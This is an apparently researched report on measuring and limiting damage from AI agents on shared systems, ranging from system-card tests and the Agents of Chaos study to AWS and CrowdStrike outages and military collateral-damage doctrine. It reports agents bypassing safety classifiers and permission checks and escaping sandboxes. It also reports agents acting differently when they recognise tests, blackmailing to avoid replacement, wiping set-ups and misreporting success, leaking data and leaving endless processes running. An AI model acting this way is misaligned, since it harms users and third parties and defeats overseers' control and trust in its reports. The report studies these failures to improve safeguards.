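AI developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic names two tests dedicated to destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of goals that users set. One uses a synthetic backend, an imitation of the systems the agent would work on. The other resamples transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tester stops a recorded session at some point and has the model under test produce a new next step.

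The two designs have different limits. A simulated environment can show the result of a destructive command without any real loss, but somebody has to invent the systems and decide which depend on which. A recorded session contains a real user's messy project, but once the new model does something the old one didn't, the recording can't show what would have happened next. The tester can then score the command but can't measure the damage it would have done.

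The results for later models are mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internals suggested that it represented these actions as transgressions while taking them, so knowing the rules better might not have stopped it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier ones. It was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) called Opus 5.5 "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions".

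These statements compare models on the same simulated scenarios, which is useful for choosing between models. Like the escape rates on SandboxEscapeBench, they don't give the administrator of a shared system a rate to expect.

Anthropic gives one figure from actual use. When it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions showed the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. But a completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need a hundred of them for one task. If every such case fell in a different task, 0.01% of completions would be 1% of tasks.

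Anthropic also acknowledges gaps in its tests. Its automated audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated situations, has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, where one would expect damage to spread through a shared system. An outside partner, not the audit, discovered Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic has since widened its tests, and Opus 5.5 also faced longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Mythos 5.2 includes a test of whether the model will publish harmful content to public package stores, where one bad upload can reach people who have never heard of the agent.

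OpenAI also used resampling to test GPT-5.5. It had the model respond to a representative set of prompts and graded misaligned actions by severity, according to *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, possibly because it acts more aggressively as an agent. A severity scale is better than a plain count because it separates a stray temporary file from a lost database, but Mowshowitz notes that the card doesn't define level 3, which he takes to mean real trouble.

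In a test described in the same card, an automated classifier caught 20 of 21 such severe cases. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could still be around 20%. When OpenAI widened the set to 63 borderline cases, the classifier caught only 69%. A developer that relies on such a classifier to count severe actions will therefore undercount them.

### Agents of Chaos

Benchmarks and system cards mostly use invented situations, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six agents that ran around the clock. Twenty AI researchers were invited to interact with the agents for two weeks and try to break them. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory it could edit, a chat account and, in most cases, an email account. The agents could use their tools without restriction and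 run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, so almost nothing they did required them to exceed a permission.

The agents still did a fair amount of damage. One agent, Ash, had promised to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. That person asked it to delete the email containing the secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After asking for confirmation, it wiped its own email set-up, which had taken the researchers a long time to install and which the owner then had to rebuild by hand. Ash reported that the secret had been deleted, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

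This case shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. A snapshot of Ash's machine would have shown the email gone, as requested, along with the rest of the email set-up. But the email was still on the provider's server, which a tester might not have thought to record, so the agent had done the damage without achieving the goal.

Agents also leaked private data. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another agent disclosed its fictional owner's social security and bank account numbers. Disclosure changes nothing on the machine that leaks the data, so SABENCH's scoring would catch these cases only if it treated the agent's reply as an action.

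Some of the changes outlasted the task. Ash, asked to monitor a file, started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, they kept doing so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One of them also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. On a shared server, processes like these would keep using other people's capacity long after everyone had forgotten the request.

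Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. The paper describes eleven case studies of failure and some attempts that the agents resisted, but without a count of all attempts, no one can calculate a failure rate. The participants were also trying to cause trouble, so their requests were very different from those agents would receive in two weeks of ordinary office work.

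The study has no control group, so it is hard to tell what caused some of the damage. In one case, a researcher sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working. The server might have stopped even without an agent. A control could have been an identical mail account without an agent, or a human assistant who received the same requests. The researchers also misjudged a cause themselves when they thought two agents were stuck in an endless exchange, and the alarmed owner shut one down. They later learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

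The agents were also less autonomous than the study's title suggests. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people initiated most of what the agents did. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent with broad permissions will do lasting damage at the request of someone with no authority over it, but it provides much less evidence about what such an agent would break while doing a legitimate job unsupervised.

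### How much 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a tester does want a rate, runs an agent on 300 independent tasks and finds no damage at all. If the true chance of damage per task is $p$, the probability of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which is just under 0.01, or 1%. For any large number of clean runs $n$, the answer is close to $3/n$.

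If an organisation gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day, the test result is therefore consistent with anything from zero to 10 damaging failures a day. To lower the upper limit to one failure in ten days, the tester would need about 30,000 clean runs.

SABENCH's 201 tasks may not be independent, because they come from 47 templates, each of which the researchers filled in four or five times with different names and details. A model with no violations on 201 independent tasks could have a true violation rate of up to 1.5%. But if a model tends to handle all versions of a template in the same way, the benchmark contains closer to 47 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 6%. The researchers allow for this by computing their margins of error over templates. Running the same task 300 times has the same weakness in an extreme form, because it tests only one situation.

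The size of each failure matters even more for a blast-radius limit. Suppose 299 out of 300 damaging failures take down one server each and the last takes down 220. A test with a handful of failures will almost certainly contain only small ones, so the average damage will look small. Adding more runs helps, but slowly. It usually takes less testing to look for the worst case directly, by putting the agent in situations where a large failure is possible, although the tester then can't say how often those situations arise.

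### Agents that suspect a test

All of this assumes that an agent works in the laboratory as it would in real use, but there is good evidence that models can often tell the difference. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's card for that model, one of the 11 that SABENCH tested. Opus 4.6 said less often than its predecessor that it might be in a test, but further analysis inside and outside the company suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Counting such remarks therefore underestimates how often models recognize tests. Anthropic's later analyses of Mythos 5.1's internals again found unspoken awareness of tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

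Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, in which Claude Opus 4 could threaten a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed him in about 55% of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to either conclusion may also have affected its choice. Still, a gap that wide would obscure most of the differences between models that system cards report.

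An agent that suspects its environment isn't real can also become more careless, because it has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access gained unauthorised access to real systems. The bias could therefore go either way, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

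If the agent recognises 90% of tests and does no damage in those, only a tenth of the runs show its normal behaviour. The chance of damage in any one test is then $0.1p$, where $p$ is the chance of damage per task when the agent behaves normally, so the 300 clean runs limit $p$ to about 10% instead of 1%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that allows up to about 100 failures a day. More runs of the same test would tighten the limit only if the agent failed to recognise some of them, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the share it recognises.

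Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested did little to distort the results for Opus 4.6, but he expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. Resampling real sessions is probably the best available remedy, because most of what the model reads then comes from actual work. The tester still has to guess what damage a command would have done.

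## Tests on live systems: staged release, fault injection and rollback

Operators of large systems do some of their testing on live systems, because these contain the dependencies that a laboratory leaves out. These tests can do real damage, so operators have developed ways to keep it small. Most of these methods long predate AI agents.

### Independent cells and shuffle sharding

AWS uses independent cells to stop faults from spreading. Its *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight servers. If every server handles every customer, one customer's harmful request can crash a server, then each server that takes over the work, until all eight are down. Dividing the servers into four fixed pairs limits the fault to one pair and the quarter of customers who use it.

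Shuffle sharding instead gives each customer one of all the possible pairs, of which there are

$$\binom{8}{2} = \frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28$$

A fault that takes out one customer's pair then completely cuts off only the customers on exactly the same pair, about 1 in 28.

Many other customers lose one of their two servers. Of the 28 pairs, 12 share one server with the failed pair and 15 share none. With 280 customers spread evenly, 10 lose service, 120 are left with one server and 150 keep both. Fixed pairs would have cut off 70. Shuffle sharding therefore affects more customers (130 instead of 70), but 120 of them can continue if their software retries failed requests on the other server. The six surviving servers also need spare capacity for the diverted traffic, about 29% more each if customers had been splitting their requests evenly.

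If the servers are independent, an operator can check this bound by counting, without causing any failures. The bound fails if all eight servers load the same faulty update or need the same login service. It also covers only the harm that one customer can do, but an agent often works as an administrator. An agent with credentials for all eight servers can stop them all, however the operator distributes the customers.

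### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator applies a change to a few machines, watches them for a set time and then moves on to larger groups. Engineers call the first group a canary and the waiting period bake-in time. If the canary fails, the operator learns that the change is harmful when it has affected only a few machines.

CrowdStrike skipped this step in July 2024. Its Windows security software runs partly in the kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

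CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the format for these rules, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values. The computer crashed when a rule first required the software to look up the twenty-first value. The program that checked new files also expected 21 values, so it approved the file containing that rule. The earlier tests and the first files CrowdStrike released had a wildcard in the last field, so the software never looked up the missing value.

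CrowdStrike had no limit on how many machines could receive the file at once. It staged new versions of its software, starting with its own computers and early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it did not stage the rules, which it treated as configuration data that had to keep pace with new attacks. If the first stage had covered one machine in a thousand, the same file would have crashed about 8,500 computers. CrowdStrike now releases rules to a canary group first and then to larger and larger groups, and customers have more control over when they receive them.

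The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the broad economic and social effects to the enterprises that use CrowdStrike, many of which run critical services. A limit set as a share of machines would have made this look like a small event.

A staged release tests a change only in combination with whatever else is running at the time. The software with the missing value went through CrowdStrike's staged process in February 2024 and caused no trouble for nearly five months, because no rule used the extra field. Staging can also miss rare faults, since one that affects a single machine in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing up in a first stage of 1,000. And an agent may make a different change every time, in which case the success of its last change is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

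### Dry runs and caps on simultaneous changes

In a dry run, a tool lists the changes it would make without making them. The operator can then compare the list with the agent's scope and limit. This works well for direct changes, but the list leaves out downstream effects.

The list can also go out of date before the tool acts on it. AWS traces its October 2025 outage to a check with this weakness. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, publishes its network addresses through DNS, the internet's directory of names. One program writes plans for the directory entries, and three independent copies of another program apply them. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On 19 October one copy ran so late that its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old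 plans, then deleted the plan that was now live. At 11:48 p.m. this removed DynamoDB's main address for the Northern Virginia region from the directory, and the automation could not restore it.

Many operators also cap the number of machines that may change at once, as AWS did after its storage outage in 2017. Operators can easily test a cap by requesting one more change than it allows and checking whether the system refuses. But a cap offers little protection when a single change does all the damage. Here the loss of one directory entry was enough, so even a cap of one change at a time would have allowed it. A rule against leaving the entry empty might have stopped it, and AWS has promised to add protections against incorrect plans.

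The failure then spread to services that depend on DynamoDB. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps track of its physical machines through short leases, and it needs DynamoDB to renew them. Existing virtual servers kept running, but the leases on the machines beneath them began to expire. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., EC2 had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. After that, a backlog of network settings meant that new servers started without working connections. Some load balancers failed their health checks as a result, and the automation removed healthy capacity from service. This time, nothing capped how much capacity a load balancer could remove in this way, and AWS is adding such a cap.

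Some of the damage spread across regions, the large separate groups of data centres that should fail independently. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not run queries in any region with one common type of credential, because a defect meant that Redshift in every region called a service in Northern Virginia.

### Fault injection

Engineers can look for links like these by causing failures on purpose, using the method in *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the manifesto with the rule about minimising blast radius. They choose a measure of normal service, such as successful logins per minute, and predict that it will hold steady. They then disable something for a small part of the system and compare that part with a similar part they left alone. If they cut two of the 200 servers off from the login server and nobody can log in to those two, they have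 found the dependency without disrupting the other 198.

The comparison group supplies a measured baseline, since ordinary fluctuations should affect both groups alike.

A small experiment can miss failures that appear only at scale. EC2 collapsed because it had to renew the leases on a huge number of machines at once, and AWS had no established recovery procedure for that situation. EC2 could probably have renewed the leases on two machines without difficulty. AWS already tested its systems at scale and is now adding tests of this recovery.

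Fault injection also tests only the components present during the experiment. CrowdStrike's software had passed fault-injection tests for Windows certification, but only with the rule files that existed at the time. The company has since promised fault injection for the rule files as well. Other failures are too damaging to cause deliberately. Few companies would let an agent delete their main database to test a deletion limit, even though that is the failure they most need the limit to prevent.

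### Rollback and what it cannot undo

Rollback returns a system to its state before a change. An operator can test it by making a harmless change, reversing it and checking that everything matches. How much damage happens in the meantime depends on speed. If harm accumulates at a steady rate $v$, the total before the rollback finishes is

$$H = v\,(t_d + t_r)$$

where $t_d$ is the time it takes to notice the problem and $t_r$ the time it takes to reverse the change. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes for both, so Microsoft's estimate implies an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. With a cap of 1,000 devices a minute, an equally slow response would have limited the damage to 78,000.

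Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update, which is roughly normal.

In the Amazon outage, reversing the change also did not immediately restore service. Engineers had restored all the directory entries by 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours while other services worked through their backlogs. A rollback test that checked only the directory would have passed despite that continuing disruption.

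Rollback cannot reverse every effect. During the outage, people calling companies that use AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS said it would fill in the delayed reporting data by 28 October, but the failed calls were lost.

This matters more for agents than for most older automation, because many agents send messages and handle private data. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and replace leaked passwords, but it can't make a customer forget an email or make medical records confidential again after strangers have copied them. Customers may not come back even if the company repairs every system. GuardedAct's formula discounts damage from actions that are easy to reverse, so it understates the damage wherever serious harm can occur before the reversal. For actions like sending or publishing, the limit has to apply before the agent acts.

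### Agents on live infrastructure

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on AI in network and IT operations. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs. They also warn against treating a safeguard as proven for agents just because it works in ordinary network operations.

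*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs the live network of a major cloud provider. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. Separate agents classify each incident, plan a repair, carry it out and check the result. Before each repair, the system uses a map of the network to estimate which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong. It also checks that spare equipment could take over and that other work in progress would not add to the damage. It blocks any repair above a set threshold and refers it to a person. Other rules cap how many devices the agents can affect at once, and the system reverses a repair automatically if service gets worse.

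Malik reports that the system resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories by itself, and that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius. This is close to the evidence an operator would want, but the paper doesn't give the number of actions, so readers can't work out how high the true breach rate could be. Malik also doesn't explain how the team measured the actual damage. If the measurements relied on the same map as the predictions, both would miss damage through an unmapped link. The actions could also have stayed within the predicted limits because the predictions were too high.

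The system applies a kind of staged release to the agents. They start by suggesting repairs and can progress to acting without approval in particular categories. Promotion depends on their success rate and speed, and on how often they act unnecessarily, trigger a rollback or have a person overrule them. None of these criteria measures the size of a failure, so an agent with 999 good repairs and one region-wide outage would have a success rate of 99.9%.

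*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. In this design, how much an agent may do alone depends on the type of action and where it takes place.

| Action | Development | Staging (a rehearsal copy) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | automatic | automatic | automatic |
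| Propose a change | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Change the system directly | automatic | automatic, with a notification | needs approval |
| Delete | needs approval | needs approval | forbidden |

The person who approves a change sees the exact command and the result of a dry run. The approval covers only that command and expires after a while, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. This safeguard is sensible, but it is less effective if people approve almost everything.

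Each agent also has an action budget, which limits how many changes it may make in a given period. After repeated failed repairs of the same object, a rule called a circuit breaker halts the agent and hands the incident to a person. For example, if an agent keeps restarting a web service that is failing because of a faulty database, no single restart breaks a rule, but the circuit breaker stops the series. Like any other cap, the action budget may not prevent serious damage, because a single change can cause it. Similarly, the design forbids reducing a service to zero copies but allows a cut from fifty copies to one, though in production a person would have to approve it.

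Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and says which experiments the design still needs. The most relevant would use fault injection to test the limit itself. A tester would switch off the outer safeguards one at a time and confirm that the remaining one still prevents the damage. Without this test, nobody knows whether the layers are independent or would all fail for the same reason.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that is much more cautious. Scientists use it to run large computations on shared research computers, and its agents write the programs and diagnose failures. An agent works under its user's identity, so it has no access that the user lacks. It may edit files in the user's project folders freely, but it needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where it might change its own permission settings.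 It also needs approval each time it submits a computation to the shared machines.

In one case, the agents helped reproduce the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole. Two runs failed because some required software images were missing. An agent found the cause, rebuilt the missing images with the user's approval and submitted a third run, which completed all 55 jobs. This shows that an agent can do useful work within the limits, but it doesn't test the limits, because the agent never tried to exceed its permissions or submit a job without approval. Thareja and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and say the system's main users have been its developers and close collaborators.

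The developers have also kept every existing approval requirement for state-changing actions. They first want evidence that agents can perform these actions reliably without correction, and the system now records what happens after each failed run to provide it. At the time of writing, they had collected no user feedback for evaluation. The approval rule limits who can start a computation, but not how much of the shared machines it uses once it is running. In one test, a step that normally took seconds occupied a slot for forty minutes while the status page showed no failure. The developers then added a warning for unusually long steps.

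### Official guidance

Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners covers some of these methods, including staged release. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. According to TechInformed's summary, the guidance advises organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data before giving them more autonomy.

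The agencies ask organisations to limit the blast radius and to assess how failures might affect their operations. An organisation could meet the first request by dividing up its network and the second with a written exercise, without ever triggering the limit and measuring what happens. The agencies also ask for continuing "visibility and assurance", which could include such a test but doesn't require one.

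The US government's AI task force and company leaders have set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Reuters, six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

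In early December the standards had not yet come out, so it was unclear whether they would require companies to test each limit or only to have one. An auditor could read a company's rule against restarting more than 20 servers to confirm that it exists, but someone has to request a 21st restart to find out whether it works. The commitments cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which run much of the infrastructure that other organisations share.

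## Military doctrine: estimating collateral damage before a cyber operation

An armed force planning to disable an adversary's computers can rarely test the operation on a few machines first, as an operator can on its own systems, so it has to estimate what would happen to everyone else who depends on those computers. The law of war requires this kind of assessment, and the US military has a detailed method for estimating collateral damage from bombs and shells. Since the late 1990s, lawyers and officers have tried to extend both the law and the method to computer networks.

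### What the law of war requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack military targets but not civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality, defined in Article 51, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the precautions in Article 57, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack when it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its armed forces apply a very similar rule of proportionality.

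Both sides of this test are predictions. A commander who reasonably expected little harm has not broken the rule even if the attack causes a great deal, so an attack's legality is not evidence that it did little damage. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, part of an online guide to cyber law, the duty of care towards civilians applies to every military operation and grows with the risk. Each party to a conflict must also protect the civilians under its own control against the effects of attacks.

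CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, Estonia, brought together the legal experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, which applies the law of war to cyber operations. The first edition came out in 2013 and the second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. Larsson (2025) reviewed 74 papers in *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* and considers the Manual the most detailed work in the field. But the Manual is expert opinion rather than a treaty, and Larsson notes that no such case has yet come to trial under international law.

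*Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts indirect effects as collateral damage, as well as direct ones. If an attack blocks satellite navigation signals, for example, the attacker must also weigh the accidents it is likely to cause among civilian ships and aircraft that rely on them. However, the manual's proportionality rule covers only effects the planners should have expected. If they took every feasible precaution and still could not have known that a hospital used the target's network, the harm to the hospital does not make the attack disproportionate.

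### Whether lost data counts as damage

Proportionality weighs deaths, injuries and damage to objects, and the Manual's experts disagreed about when a computer is damaged. Most thought that a loss of function counts as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. Some also counted losses that could be fixed by reinstalling the operating system or restoring data. Most held that data is not itself an object, so erasing it counts only if something stops working as a result. A minority wanted to protect at least the data that civilians depend on, such as bank and tax records.

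Suppose an attack on a military server also erases a town's property records but leaves every civilian computer running. On the majority's view, there is no collateral damage to weigh, even though residents may spend years establishing who owns what. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues, however, that digital files deserve the same protection as paper ones. It also treats an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, even if it causes no physical damage.

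In *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* (2016), Romanosky and Goldman wrote that the term traditionally means unintended physical damage to civilians or their property. They criticized existing frameworks for not directly addressing damage to data, at least publicly. In *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (2017), they argue that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage, and propose ways for the military and law enforcement to estimate it.

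The qualifier "publicly" was correct. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) already counted the results of effects "chiefly or wholly within cyberspace" as damage, even temporary ones, but the Joint Chiefs had not approved this instruction to US commands for public release.

Allies also differ over terms. The United States entered a reservation to NATO's cyber doctrine, asking for the removal of passages that it believes mischaracterise "unintended effects". CCDCOE is preparing a third edition of the Manual in a project planned to run from 2021 to 2026.

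### The US method for physical weapons

The US method first became public in May 2011, when the Department of Defense released its 2009 version, *No-Strike and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, under freedom-of-information law. In the 2015 version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell each regional command to keep a list of things its forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list can include "virtual" entities such as websites, which analysts identify by internet address and, where they can, by the location of the machines.

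Before an attack, planners have to answer five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

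Analysts estimate collateral damage in up to five increasingly detailed levels. Reference tables give a radius within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk, and the analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. If something does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which usually has a smaller radius but places more restrictions on the attack.

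Level 1 uses one radius for almost every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon, and levels 3 and 4 consider particular weapons and ways of using them. With invented radii of 1,000 metres at level 1, 500 at level 2 and 300 at level 3, an attack on an arms depot 400 metres from a school would get a high collateral damage estimate at levels 1 and 2 and a low one at level 3. The method then supports an attack, but only under the restrictions that level 3 assumes. These restrictions can make the mission more dangerous for the attackers or less likely to succeed, so planners have a reason to stop at the first low estimate.

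People can still get hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing on open ground. At level 4, it is 1% structural damage to nearby buildings.

The radius also allows for two kinds of error, which the method combines as

$$TE_{90} = \sqrt{CE_{90}^2 + TLE_{90}^2}$$

Here $CE_{90}$ is the distance from the aiming point within which 90% of the weapons should land, and $TLE_{90}$ is the distance within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time. With errors of 6 and 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres.

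The figures come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, and are rounded up in the tables as a precaution. If an attack has several aiming points, the highest estimate for any of them normally applies to the whole target. Where possible, analysts should use images no more than 90 days old, because estimates go out of date as people move and buildings change use.

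The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed, and that it ignores unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians and secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank catching fire. They warn commanders not to treat the results as "ground truth". They also report that most collateral damage incidents result from attacking a misidentified target. The rest of the analysis can't prevent these incidents, because it estimates the damage around whatever target the planners have chosen.

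Even the physical estimates may be poorly calibrated. A critic quoted in Defense Daily argues that a better model could correct both overestimates, which needlessly hold commanders back, and underestimates, which endanger civilians.

### The casualty cutoff and who approves an attack

At level 5, analysts estimate civilian casualties using tables of how many people different kinds of building usually contain. Every "dual-use" target, meaning a military target that also serves civilians, has to go through this step. Power grids and national communications networks are typical examples.

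Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst compared the estimate with a casualty cutoff that the president, the defence secretary or a regional commander had set for the operation. Suppose the cutoff was 10 and the analyst expected 14 casualties by day but 3 at night. The night attack fell below the cutoff, but the day attack counted as sensitive and needed a separate, higher-level review, where senior officials could still approve it. The cutoff therefore determined who made the decision but did not limit the harm they could approve.

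The US military removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many casualties are acceptable. The Department of Defense says its estimation process is rigorous.

Unlike most blast-radius limits, the doctrine weighs harm against military advantage, so it permits some harm, and more when the target matters more. An operator who lets an agent work on shared infrastructure usually permits no harm to other users, however valuable the task. A blast-radius limit is also easier for an outsider to check, because anyone can count failed servers and compare the total with a cap, whereas Larsson quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's remark that military advantage and civilian casualties "have no common denominator".

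### No reference tables for networks

The 2015 method does not apply to cyber operations. In an appendix, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that no joint method exists for estimating collateral damage from these operations, and advise commands to work with US Cyber Command to develop a repeatable one that uses the same five questions. They warn that damage can cascade through networks that combatants and civilians share, and that planners need extensive intelligence to identify these indirect effects.

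The second question, about what lies within range, is especially hard for a network. The Joint Chiefs explain that a thousand miles of physical distance may matter less than the number of links between two systems, or than similarities in their code. A server in the same room as the target may have no connection to it, while one on another continent may run the same software and be open to the same attack. An analyst can draw a circle on a map and then find out what is inside it, but has to know a network's connections before drawing the equivalent boundary.

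According to a comparison of physical attacks and cyberattacks by the US National Academies, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in physical attacks. The direct effects of a cyberattack can also often be reversed quickly. A table of tested radii covers only direct effects, so even a perfect equivalent for cyber weapons would leave out most of the harm that matters.

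Romanosky and Goldman argue that collateral damage is easier to estimate for physical operations than for cyber operations because the definitions are well established, the weapons are well understood and the legal frameworks are reasonably clear. A warhead's blast varies with the terrain, but engineers can measure it on a test range and apply the result elsewhere. The harm from disabling a server depends mainly on who uses it, which engineers can't learn from a test on a different network.

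Cyber Command considered the military's standard procedure for choosing targets, which includes collateral damage estimation. It rejected the procedure in 2016 as "optimized for lethal effects but sub-optimized for nonlethal effects", according to declassified documents that Larsson cites.

The general US doctrine for cyberspace operations, *JP 3-12*, refers planners to the Joint Chiefs' instruction for guidance on collateral damage. The 2015 version of that instruction contained no method for cyber operations. The Pentagon has classified the current version and *JP 3-12*'s appendix on planning, so a method may exist that is not public.

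The public parts of the doctrine rely on judgement and senior approval. FAS's *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) quotes an earlier edition of the doctrine, which required "careful consideration of projected effects" and attention to foreign policy. That edition also required national-level approval for offensive cyber operations, whereas under the method for bombs, only the riskier attacks go to a higher authority.

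Planners who can't estimate the harm from an operation may abandon it. In *Cyber War Could Cause Global Collateral Damage*, the journalist Alex Goldman (2009) cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon dropped a plan to attack Iraq's banking system in 2003 because it feared collateral damage. Security experts told Goldman that such an attack could have done harm around the world.

### The UK's three principles

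The UK's National Cyber Force combines military and intelligence staff and carries out cyber operations daily. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits it to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. "Accountable" means the operations comply with domestic and international law and with national values. "Precise" means staff time and target each operation using a deep understanding of the systems involved. "Calibrated" means staff assess each operation's impact in context, including the risk of escalation, and revise the assessment as circumstances change.

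The force says it designs its tools to be predictable and controllable, with risks in proportion to the intended result. Its staff survey the technical environment before and during an operation. Proposals go through several approval stages covering feasibility, benefits and risks. The force also tries to learn from proposals it never carries out. Ministers approve its activities, and a judicial commissioner and a parliamentary committee oversee them.

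Like the six cyber agencies' advice on agents, these procedures are sensible but contain no quantity an outsider could check. The force gives no threshold for acceptable harm, no unit for measuring it and no example of an operation it rejected. It also says that most of its framework must remain secret.

The force also acknowledges that its effects are hard to measure. It can often tell whether a piece of technology has stopped working, but not how far this hindered the adversary. Unintended effects on third parties may be even harder to detect, because its staff have less reason to monitor third-party systems.

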